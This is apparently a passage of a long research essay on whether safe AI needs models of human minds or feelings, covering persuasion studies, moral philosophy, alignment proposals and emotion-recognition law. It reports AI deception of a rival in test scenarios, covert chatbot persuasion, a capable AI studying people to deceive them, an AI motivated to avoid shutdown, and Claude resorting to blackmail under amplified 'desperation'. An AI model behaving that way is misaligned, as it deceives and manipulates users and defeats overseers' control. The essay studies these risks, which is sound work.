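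Shah agreed that an AI is harder to oversee when its proper work resembles manipulation, but was much more optimistic about oversight. Shah also thought that how much an AI learns about people depends largely on its task. A system for sales or marketing, unlike one for physics, has to learn a great deal about them, so Shah favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering where possible. But Shah thought a plan that relied on AI without human models was far less likely to succeed than one that relied on good oversight.

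The most serious problem they discussed is that overseeing an AI teaches it about people. If people judge only its results, such as whether an equation predicts an orbit, the AI needs to learn little about the judges. But an AI can reach a correct result in a dangerous way, so people may also want to judge how it reasons, and each such judgement carries information about the person who makes it. Shah guessed, with made-up figures, that this kind of feedback might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten but add only 1% to a sales system, which already has a lot of it.

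Developers who give an AI feedback on its reasoning therefore teach it about the people it might deceive, but without that feedback, the AI may come to reason in ways that nobody understands. Garrabrant did not claim to know which risk is worse, but argued that they are different enough for researchers to work on both, and that few people were working on AI without human models.

An AI's ignorance of human minds might also stop protecting people as AI improves. Shah accepted that an AI somewhat more capable than people could hardly carry out an elaborate deception if it knew nothing about them. But a vastly more capable one with goals of its own might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study people, and it could learn about them quickly. Garrabrant agreed that developers could not rely on this approach forever.

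### Where ignorance is practical

Kumar and Garrabrant raised several of the difficulties themselves. Any task that people set contains some information about people. A transit system is for human passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains clues about its designer. People also leave a lot unsaid when they describe what they want, and an AI without a human model would have trouble filling the gaps.

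The way developers now build AI is an even bigger obstacle. In 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in computer-generated worlds would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Chatbots pick up these models by learning from human text, so developers who wanted a chatbot without them would have to train a new one on different data.

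Kumar and Garrabrant also doubted that a compromise makes sense. They wrote that developers should model people very well to the extent that doing so is a good idea, and not at all to the extent that it is a bad one. But their argument about audits gives some support to a compromise. If the share of bad transit designs that look good fell from 90% to 50%, the share of approved designs that are good would rise from a tenth to a sixth.

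The case for keeping an AI ignorant of human minds remains strong for some narrow scientific systems. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, doesn't need to understand its users' feelings. Researchers can check its predictions against laboratory measurements, and a protein's shape doesn't depend on what they want. The developer of such a system loses little by keeping chat logs, staff emails and reviewers' comments out of its training data. The case weakens if the system also has to discuss its results with people or decide which of a patient's symptoms matter most.

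*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes restricting a scientific system's goals instead of its knowledge. Its "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain what it observes and give probabilities for answers to questions, but it would not try to bring anything about. These could presumably include theories about people, since it would observe them too. In the transit example, it might know which designs reviewers like, but it would have no goal that led it to exploit that knowledge. In medicine or economics, this would work better than keeping the system ignorant of people, if developers could make sure that it never acquired goals. The paper treats the possibility that it might acquire them as a risk developers would have to manage.

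### Does knowing a person give power over them?

The argument about manipulation depends on the assumption that an AI that knows more about people has more power over them. Researchers have tested part of this assumption by giving AI systems personal information and measuring whether they become more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings as conflicting.

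Some early results were worrying. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported seven small studies, with 1,788 people in total, in which messages from ChatGPT had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher when they debated GPT-4 with this information than when they debated a person without it.

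That comparison changes both the opponent and the information. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates the effect of the information. The researchers originally reported a significant difference between these two conditions, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) explained in *Author Correction* that this result came from a calculation error. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a margin of error from a 2.9% reduction to a 127.6% increase. They may well have helped, but the experiment was too small to establish that. People who received the same facts about their opponents did not become detectably more persuasive.

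In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models. Some models received the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and others also trained on or used details such as age and party. Personalisation made the models slightly more persuasive, moving opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than 1 point.

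Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked better, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But it also made the models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

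These results don't show that human models are harmless. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model to predict, from earlier conversations, which of several possible replies would change a person's mind the most. Choosing replies this way made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive, about five times the average effect of personalisation, but added only 0.6 points for models from the leading companies. This predictor is a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, even though it mostly contains information about people in general. Withholding a user's age and political party from a chatbot would not remove that information.

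### Persuading without finding out

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a persuader needs to know its target's mind. In the paper's game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular policy proposal out of three. The target knows only some of the proposals' effects, and the persuader wins by revealing the right facts and withholding others. For example, suppose the proposals concern AI, the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, and the target values rapid development and public trust. The persuader should reveal that A speeds up development, but not that proposal B does so too and also raises public trust.

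The first target was a program that always chose the option that best fit its assigned values and the facts it had. When the persuader could see those values and facts, OpenAI's model o3 won 65% of the time and people won 22%. When the persuader had to learn them by asking, o3 won 6% and people won 29%. The model revealed more facts and asked fewer questions than people. It might have failed because it planned poorly over several steps, and newer models may do better.

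The researchers then had people play the program's role. When the persuaders couldn't see what their targets knew and valued, o3 succeeded 51% of the time and human persuaders 34%. Seeing that information made no clear difference to either. People are open to rhetoric and often volunteer what they want, so a fluent persuader can succeed without investigating. But the results with the program show how much personal information can help a persuader when the target responds only to relevant facts. A careful tenant comparing two settlement offers may respond more like the program than most people do.

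Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three similarly promising stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and rank them again. Some versions of the AI fitted their arguments to the person's demographics and values, without changing the evidence or the recommendation. This raised the share of people who changed their rankings from 35% to 59%, and roughly doubled the odds of a larger shift towards the AI's ranking. Matching the AI's style to the person's personality had no reliable effect on their choices.

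Values probably matter more here than in a political argument because no ranking was clearly best. An adviser who knows that someone wants security can emphasise the safest feature of any stock. People noticed that the tailored AI had influenced them more, but they didn't rate it as more trustworthy or more correct. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys could therefore miss the effect.

An AI can also influence a user it knows nothing about. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people made decisions in a fictional scenario they had no prior knowledge of. The results suggest that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, even when the assistant doesn't tailor anything to them.

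### Weeks of acquaintance

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice every day for five days. One version of the chatbot remembered the earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire, and a third had neither. Over the five days, people changed their views of how competent and useful the chatbot was and how close they felt to it. These changes came mainly from repeated use, but personalisation did affect how people sought advice and what they disclosed.

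In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. Those who already used AI could import a summary of their preferences from their previous assistant. After four weeks, the researchers instructed some of the chatbots to argue quietly against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Eight weeks of this shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open argument with a chatbot at the end of the study shifted another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

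The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few chances to discuss basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40% of the people with the covert chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned it. The study didn't compare chatbots that knew more or less about their users, so we can't tell what familiarity contributed, but it does show that weeks of familiarity give a chatbot little influence over a subject that hardly ever comes up. The tenant, by contrast, brings up the eviction unprompted, just as other people bring up a quarrel or a lost job.

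### Traits are not feelings

Nearly all these experiments based personalisation on lasting facts about people, such as their age, personality, values or opinions. An AI can't learn from those facts that someone is frightened this evening. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare test of something closer to feelings. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset and argued with GPT-4 Turbo about opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the model received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals.

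Before people knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot that used it as more persuasive than the one that didn't, at 3.75 compared with 2.33 on a seven-point scale. Across the whole study, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. When the researchers revealed the sensing halfway through, the gap in ratings shrank, but they found no clear change in its effect on opinions. One participant who knew about the sensing still couldn't tell what the chatbot was doing with it.

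This is a large effect from a very small study, and knowledge of people's feelings may not explain it. A changing heart rate or pupil size is an ambiguous sign of emotion, and nobody checked whether the model's inferences were right. The chatbots without signals also lacked the instruction to infer the person's state and adapt, so the instruction may have caused part of the effect. With sensing on, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more direct assertions, which could be persuasive whatever the listener feels. A better comparison would give the other chatbots the same instructions, but with signals from a different person.

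All these experiments also leave out a major advantage of knowing how people feel, which is that a manipulator can use it to choose whom to target, when and about what. The researchers made those choices for the AI and then measured the average change in opinion. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to single out susceptible users, but such targeting would barely change an average across all users. To measure this advantage, researchers would have to let an AI choose its own targets and moments, which they could justify only with simulated users or very harmless goals.

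## Must a safe AI care about feelings, or is predicting them enough?

A safe AI probably doesn't have to feel anything, but predicting feelings isn't enough. It also has to give weight to people's feelings and interests when it chooses what to do.

An AI could understand fear well enough to choose which frightened person to manipulate, and on which evening, without caring about that person. People who say that a safe AI must care about feelings can mean several things. Suppose a chatbot could calm a tenant by falsely saying that her eviction notice is invalid. Some people claim that a system without feelings couldn't know this would be wrong. Others think it could know, but that knowing wouldn't keep it from lying. Still others accept that it might behave well in every test, but say that nobody should trust it to keep doing so.

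### Where moral knowledge comes from

Sentimentalism is the view that morality depends on feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reasoning alone can neither tell people what is right nor move them to do it. Hume thought people come to feel one another's pleasures and pains through sympathy, which is now usually called empathy. They therefore take a special kind of pleasure in character traits that tend to do people good, and call those traits virtues. Adam Smith thought we sympathize by imagining ourselves in someone's place, and approve of what they feel if we find that we would feel much the same.

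If this is right, a system that has never felt anything lacks the source of moral knowledge. Sophie de Grouchy, who developed Smith's ideas in 1798, thought that privileged people who miss the "school of pain and adversity" do not develop enough compassion, and a chatbot has experienced no pain or adversity at all.

Rationalists think that moral judgement comes mainly from reasoning, much of it fast and unconscious. The philosopher Joshua May points out that people's moral judgements hardly change when experimenters provoke an irrelevant emotion, such as disgust at a foul smell. Their judgements do change with facts such as whether someone acted on purpose. Sentimentalists can reply that disgust at a smell is the wrong emotion to test, and that Hume himself expected a lot of reasoning to come before the feeling.

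An AI developer may not need to know who is right. In the philosopher Shaun Nichols's sentimentalist theory, moral rules are rules that feelings support. Our distress at suffering, for example, supports the rule against hurting people. But someone can apply that rule without feeling anything at the time. Smith also thought that most moral judgements apply general rules drawn from earlier emotional reactions. A language model could learn such rules from human writing, much as a person blind from birth can learn that ripe tomatoes are red. Its knowledge would be second-hand, and least reliable in situations unlike any that people have written about.

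### What psychopaths know

Psychopaths are the usual test case, because they have little guilt or sympathy but often reason normally. In *A cognitive developmental approach to morality* (1995), the psychologist James Blair compared ten psychopathic patients in British high-security hospitals with ten other patients. He told both groups about children who broke rules by hitting another child or talking in class, and asked whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Most people say that talking would then be fine but hitting would still be wrong. The psychopathic patients did not make this distinction, and they mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other patients did.

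The psychopathic patients made an odd mistake. They said that talking in class was wrong even with permission, rather than that hitting was acceptable with permission. Blair suggested that they may have wanted to look reformed, and patients in a secure hospital have good reason to want that. This possibility weakens what otherwise looks like good evidence that people need feeling to understand morality, and Nichols relies on findings of this kind.

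In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them how many most people consider wrong even without a rule against them, and asked which ones those were. The prisoners therefore could not simply condemn everything. A prisoner's overall psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but some components of the score did, and so did IQ. The philosopher Heidi Maibom argues that when psychopaths do judge badly, faulty reasoning explains it better than missing emotions.

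The later evidence suggests that many psychopaths know what is wrong but are not much moved by that knowledge. This weakens the claim that moral knowledge requires feeling, but not the worry about motivation.

### Concern without reading minds

Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are feeling, yet many are highly conscientious. In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett argued that if morality depended on empathy, autistic people should resemble psychopaths, and they plainly don't. Kennett drew the Kantian conclusion that the core of moral agency is a concern to act on good reasons. An autistic person can have that concern and work out by explicit reasoning what other people need, while a psychopath who reads people effortlessly can lack it.

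Kennett's argument works well against the idea that concern depends on reading feelings. It is weaker against sentimentalism as a whole, because people can have difficulty recognising a feeling without being indifferent to it. In *Feeling, caring, knowing* (2010), Jones, Happé and colleagues compared boys with psychopathic tendencies and autistic boys. The boys with psychopathic tendencies could work out what others thought but reported caring less about people they had hurt. The autistic boys had more trouble with this but reported caring about as much as other boys did. So the conscientious people in Kennett's argument may still be acting on feeling, even if they don't pick it up by reading faces. No human case can show what concern without any feeling would look like, since all humans have some feeling.

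The comparison suggests that better scores on emotional intelligence tests would bring a chatbot no closer to caring what happens to the tenant.

### Bloom's case against sharing feelings

Even if concern needs some feeling, it may not need shared feeling. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight that lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. People empathise more easily with those close or similar to them, and more with one named child than with thousands of unnamed ones. Bloom discusses an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old girl on a waiting list for treatment for a fatal illness. People who first imagined how Sheri felt were more inclined to move her up the list, past children with a stronger claim.

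Bloom would rather not rely on sympathy. He recommends "rational compassion", which means caring about people's welfare and reasoning about how to improve it. Hume and Smith had already noticed that sympathy favors people close to us, but they wanted to correct it. Hume proposed judging from a point of view that everyone could share, and Smith proposed imagining an impartial spectator.

Bloom's argument applies well to machines. A chatbot that shared the tenant's panic would write a worse letter, and one that felt for its user might help the tenant at the expense of a neighbour who never enters the conversation. But Bloom's view still requires someone to care how things turn out, so it isn't a defence of prediction without concern. It leaves open how a developer could build that concern into a machine.

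### Why a capable AI might be ruthless

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue in *Preventing antisocial robots* that researchers have taught machines to recognise feelings and display sympathy but have left out affect, the feeling itself, and that this promotes sociopathic behaviour. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) also compares AI to a sociopath and describes its displays of empathy as simulated to serve some selfish goal.

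Comparing an AI that lacks concern for others to a psychopath assumes that the AI has a selfish goal. A psychopath is dangerous because he wants money, sex or status and has no concern for others to restrain him. A calculator has no such concern either, but it is harmless because it has no goals of its own.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Steven Byrnes (2026), an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, tries to explain where ruthless goals would come from. Byrnes notes that an AI able to build companies or invent new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random. It might find good actions by imitating skilled people, which would mean copying their restraint along with their skill. Byrnes thinks this is why today's language models are not ruthless. Alternatively, it might search for whatever actions achieve its objective, and that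 kind of search exploits loopholes. An objective such as "it's good if the human is happy" becomes a reason to drug the human, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

Byrnes expects that AI far more capable than humans will depend on search. One commenter objected that developers already train language models with more and more reinforcement learning, and that a model might get better at pursuing outcomes while keeping the human-like goals it learned by imitation. This is probably the most important disagreement for current systems. In an earlier post, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), Byrnes took no side on whether language models would keep behaving decently as they become more powerful.

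### The drives that restrain people

People pursue outcomes too, and most aren't ruthless. In the preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts: a sketch* (2026), Byrnes hypothesizes that two kinds of reward in the brain explain why. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that people we like or admire would approve of us, even when they aren't there.

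Byrnes describes some ugly effects of sympathy in *Social drives 1* (2025). If a friend's suffering hurts you, you can help the friend, but you can also look away, decide that the friend is fine, or start to see them as an enemy. People can also manipulate you by acting distressed. Sympathy alone could be disastrous in a powerful machine. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines an AI that wants people to feel pleasure and straps everyone to tables on heroin drips.

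Byrnes would therefore combine sympathy with something like Approval Reward, which in people leads to pride in being honest and in respecting what others want. Approval Reward also responds to thoughts, so a person can feel ashamed of a plan to cheat before anyone could find out. Training a machine on visible disapproval is different, because a robot rewarded whenever its owner notices it obeying a rule learns to want its owner to notice.

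Nobody yet knows how to write such a reward into a machine, or whether it would keep working there. Byrnes admits that he pictures getting caught when he is tempted to lie, and an AI powerful enough never to get caught might lack that restraint. But people can also feel pride in front of an imaginary audience, such as a cartoon character, whom they cannot deceive or brainwash. Byrnes has gone back and forth on this. Another problem is whom the machine would care about, since people can fail to sympathize with slaves and yet feel for teddy bears.

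### Giving a machine something to lose

Christov-Moore and colleagues want to make machines vulnerable. The idea builds on a 2019 proposal by Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, which *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) summarises. A machine would have to keep a real or virtual body within safe limits, as an animal regulates its temperature and blood sugar, and could be harmed if it failed.

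Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, explain how this might lead to concern for others. An agent that can break down permanently has a reason to keep its options open, because it loses them all if it breaks down. Over a long period, its options depend on other agents, who can help or hinder it, so it has a reason to keep them in good condition too. In time, it may treat reliable partners almost as parts of itself.

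They have outlined a way to study this but have not tested it, and the argument has a gap where safety matters most, because care that depends on needing others can end when the need does. A machine that could repair itself and outwit everyone might have little reason to care about a frightened tenant. It would also have a strong motive to avoid being switched off, and avoiding shutdown is one of the behaviours that safety researchers most want to prevent. Emotion-like states can also make a model more dangerous. When researchers strengthened "desperation" in Claude, it resorted to blackmail more often.

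### Two hungry agents

Man, one of the researchers behind the vulnerability proposal, has tested a small piece of it. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) simulated two agents that both need food, though only one can reach it. At each step, that agent can eat or pass food to its partner. Their energy falls at random, and the simulation ends if either agent stays hungry for too long. The agent earns reward by reducing its "drive" $D$, a measure of how far the agent is from a healthy state.

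Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent with the food. One responded only to its own hunger. One could also see whether its partner was hungry, which they call cognitive empathy. In a third, the partner's hunger counted towards the agent's own drive, although the agent couldn't observe it:

$$D = D_{\text{own}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}.$$

They call this affective empathy. The fourth version had both.

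The agent that could see its partner's hunger but lacked the shared drive almost never shared food, and neither did the agent that lacked both. In both versions with the shared drive, the two agents survived for long periods. The agent that had the drive but couldn't see its partner's hunger handed over food indiscriminately, while the agent that had both passed food mostly when its partner needed it. The main result also held when the agents had to carry food along a line or across a field.

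The agent with only cognitive empathy unsurprisingly didn't help, since it got no reward for sharing. Agents with a motive to help but no ability to predict did help, but clumsily. The motive was only an extra term in a sum, and nobody thinks these agents felt hunger or pity, so concern, in the limited sense of giving weight to someone's needs, doesn't require sentience. The experiment doesn't show how to choose the right term for a system that deals with real people, whose needs are much harder to measure.

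### Treating Bob like yourself

Brain studies suggest that empathy involves some overlap between how people represent their own pain and other people's, and that unusually altruistic people have more of this overlap and psychopaths less. In a second test, described in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to create a similar overlap in language models to make them more honest.

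In their main scenario, the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains something expensive, which both of them want to steal, and another contains something cheap. Bob asks where the expensive thing is. The researchers counted it as deception if the model pointed Bob to the cheap one.

To train the model, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the person concerned. In one, the model wants to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The researchers ran both prompts through the model, recorded its activations at one layer, and adjusted the model to reduce the average squared difference between them:

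$$\text{loss} = \operatorname{mean}\left[(A_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{other}})^2\right].$$

They never rewarded an honest answer. The table gives the share of deceptive answers in new versions of the scenario with different rooms and objects.

| Model | Before training | When told to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
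| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

General ability barely suffered. The two larger models lost less than half a point on a ten-point test of conversation, and the smallest lost nothing. Deception also fell sharply in a workshop version of the study, from 95.2% to 15.9%, though that version tested only Mistral. The two versions' different starting rates suggest that the details of the set-up matter a good deal.

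In the two larger models, the training carried over well to other stories. Before training, all three models deceived Bob nearly every time in a treasure hunt against him. Afterwards, the larger two never did, but Mistral still did 99.7% of the time. In a story about escaping from a locked room, Mistral's deception rate fell only from 98.8% to 59.2%. The researchers also trained a tiny simulated agent that had learned to lure a rival into a trap, and afterwards it behaved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive.

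### Is that empathy?

Deception clearly fell, but it is unclear why. In the burglar story, Bob and the model want the same thing, so a model that answers Bob as it would answer itself will tell him the truth. Critics point out that people and AIs usually want different things. If you ask for coffee, the AI should bring it to you, not get one for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues checked that the trained models could still say where Bob believed an object was when the models had seen it somewhere else. Two models were always right, and the largest was right 95.2% of the time. The test did not cover cases where Bob and the model want different things.

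The internal measurements also only partly fit the theory. Deception fell by 90 points in Gemma, yet one measure of overlap across the whole model didn't change, though another did. The researchers compared their method with an instruction to be honest, but not with ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers, so we don't know whether the resemblance to empathy helped. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) directly trains models to deceive less over whole conversations. Testing both methods on the same models would be a good comparison.

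Supporters think overlap training has an advantage over rewarding good answers, because a model can learn to give good answers when watched and still have other aims. Sceptics reply that overlap training is just another way to instil a good habit, which a more capable model might drop after reflecting on its goals. Byrnes has argued that learners drop desires that don't predict reward. If so, an AI that kept learning from its own successes would gradually learn to distinguish Bob's success from its own.

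A model can also be honest without caring about people. The retrained models helped a burglar find the valuables without regard for the owner's interests.

### Trusting something that may feel nothing

The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks no such method could turn a machine that can't feel into a moral agent. In *Moral zombies* (2021), Véliz compares algorithms to the zombies of philosophy, imaginary beings that behave like people but have no experiences. Véliz argues that a being that has never felt pain or pleasure can't really understand what it means to hurt someone, so it can't act for moral reasons or be accountable for what it does.

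A machine that predicts feelings without caring about them might still be safe. People trust an autopilot because it flies reliably, whether or not it cares about the passengers. But an autopilot has a narrow job, while a chatbot meets situations that nobody tested. We trust a kind friend in a new situation because we expect them to stay kind, and we need some other reason to trust a machine that doesn't care.

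In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith, who also worked on Claude's constitution, argues that an AI's motives have to be exactly right only if we would let it shape the whole future as it saw fit. An AI that follows instructions only needs to reject "rogue" options, such as deceiving its overseers or resisting shutdown, and its reasons for rejecting them could be quite unlike a person's. Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers, which make some mistakes no human would make but are still reliable enough to use on pictures they weren't trained on.

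Carlsmith acknowledges that this reply has limits. An AI that wants some outcome badly enough may find a harmful plan that its prohibitions don't cover. Strange motives also make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in a new situation. Carlsmith thinks relying on AIs that are smarter than people and have alien drives would be extremely dangerous, even if it might work.

The best argument for giving machines something like human concern is that human-like motives would be easier for people to predict, whether or not the machines feel anything. But those motives would include human faults unless developers knew which parts to leave out, and Byrnes's work shows that they are far from knowing this. For present chatbots, testing conduct directly makes more sense, including in cases where a lie would please the user and nobody seems to be checking.

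Véliz's point about accountability still holds. If a chatbot tells the tenant that a valid notice is invalid and the tenant loses the flat, the chatbot can't be held accountable, so the people who built and sold it must be.

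## Where do laws and developers draw the line?

Since a chatbot can't be held responsible for what it does, laws put the duties on the companies that build, sell or use it. Few of these laws stop a system from inferring feelings from what people type. The European Union bans emotional inference at work and in education, but only when it relies on faces, voices or other bodily signals. China requires companies that run companion chatbots to respond when a user is in extreme distress, which is hard to do without monitoring for distress. American states mostly regulate how chatbots respond to suicidal users. The leading developers have published more detailed rules about flattery and dependence, but their models don't always follow them.

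### Europe's ban on reading emotions at work

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban's wording doesn't specify what evidence the system uses, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit it to inferences from biometric data (data about someone's body or behaviour, such as a face, a voice, a heartbeat or a way of walking). The Commission took this limit from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", so that the ban would match the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a judge could still read the ban more broadly.

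The limit has some odd results. The ban applies if a program infers that an employee is angry from the rhythm of their typing, but not if it infers the same anger from the words of an email. By the same reasoning, an employer may not use software to listen for irritation in sales calls, but may use it to search the transcripts for irritated wording. The Commission's example of permitted text analysis is a milder one, in which a system works out the tone of an article, but the definition doesn't treat text written by staff any differently.

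The ban is broad for bodily signals. An employer can't avoid it by saying its system detects an angry "attitude" instead of anger. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, it also covers recruitment and online workplaces, and the Dutch data protection authority applies it to people working from home. The ban doesn't cover pain or fatigue, so a lorry can have a camera that detects when the driver is nodding off. A broadcaster may also use a system that counts how often its newsreaders smile, as long as the system doesn't infer that they are happy.

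The Commission reads the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains that a system that looks for burnout or depression among staff remains illegal even if the employer wants to help them. The safety exception covers threats to life and health but not theft or fraud. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) points out that another exemption, for training staff, appears in the guidelines but not in the Act. An employer who relies on it therefore takes some legal risk.

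The Act's two main reasons for the ban are that emotion recognition is unreliable and that employees and students are in a weak position to object to it. The first reason is strongest for faces, which are poor evidence of what someone feels. The second applies just as much to text, since refusing to write emails is at least as hard for an employee as refusing to appear on camera. But language models infer feelings as they read, so a ban on all inference of emotion from text would be hard to reconcile with using them at work. A narrower rule could stop employers from extracting those inferences and using them against staff.

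European data protection law already restricts some emotion analysis. In 2022 the Hungarian authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls, partly because the employees were subordinate to the bank. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data rather than biometric data. The same reasoning could therefore apply to a bank that analysed its employees' messages.

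### Emotion recognition outside work

Elsewhere in the EU, emotion recognition is legal but "high-risk", a category that carries extra duties such as human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples including a call centre that analyses customers' voices and transfers angry customers to a person, and a smartwatch that tells its owner when they seem sad, even though nobody else sees the result. The draft does not specifically classify companions that work through language as high-risk, but a companion designed to infer emotions from voice or video calls could be.

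These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) summarises. It delayed the high-risk duties for emotion recognition until 2 December 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The workplace ban stayed in force.

Organisations that use emotion recognition must also tell the people exposed to it. Morais Leitão's *European Parliament approves Digital Omnibus package on AI* (2026) reports that the amendments left these duties largely unchanged and that 2 August 2026 is still the key date. But this rule uses the same biometric definition, so while a chatbot has to disclose that it is an AI, its operator has no duty under this rule to tell users that the chatbot infers their feelings from what they write.

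### China's duty to notice

China's regulators had the opposite concern, that a companion chatbot might fail to notice a user in trouble. On 27 December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules in *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025). The draft would have required providers to be able to recognise a user's state, to assess the user's emotions and degree of dependence, and to step in if they found extreme emotion or addiction. If a user explicitly spoke of suicide, a human employee would have had to take over the conversation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considered that last duty logistically complicated, which is plausible for a service with millions of users.

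The final Measures, in force since 15 July 2026, are less explicit. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's full Japanese translation, contains neither the general duty to assess emotions nor the human takeover. Instead, if providers "discover" extreme swings of emotion, the chatbot must promptly try to calm the user and encourage them to seek help. If providers discover that a user is clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm, or is suffering a serious financial loss, they must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers must therefore collect these contact details when people sign up.

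A company probably can't avoid these duties by not looking for distress, because the Measures also require providers to identify risks to users' safety promptly, while protecting their privacy. A provider that has to assess its service's safety must also examine how the service recognises users in extreme states. So although China no longer explicitly requires companies to assess every user's emotions, an AI companion that couldn't recognise despair would have trouble complying.

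The final version also applies to fewer systems. The draft covered any service that interacted with people emotionally in a human-like way, but the final Measures also require this interaction to be continuous. They exclude work assistants, customer service, educational tools and similar services without such interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that tools for a company's internal use are probably outside the rules too, because the company doesn't offer them to the public.

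Someone could reasonably support both the European and Chinese rules. Europe's ban protects employees and students from people with power over them, while China's duty protects users of companion apps from being left alone in a crisis. But an employer could misuse the same inference that might save a user's life.

### What a chatbot must do in a crisis

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companion chatbots but doesn't require them to assess users' moods. The California Legislature's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) requires operators to have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a service such as a hotline. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that operators must publish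 the protocol and report each year how many referrals they made, without including personal information.

Because California's referral rule uses the word "expresses", a company could comply with a strict reading of it by searching only for explicit statements. Its chatbot would then miss users who hide their distress in a practical request. Such cases accounted for many of recent models' failures in Transluce's tests. The law also requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods but gives no guidance on which ones, according to *New Laws 2026*.

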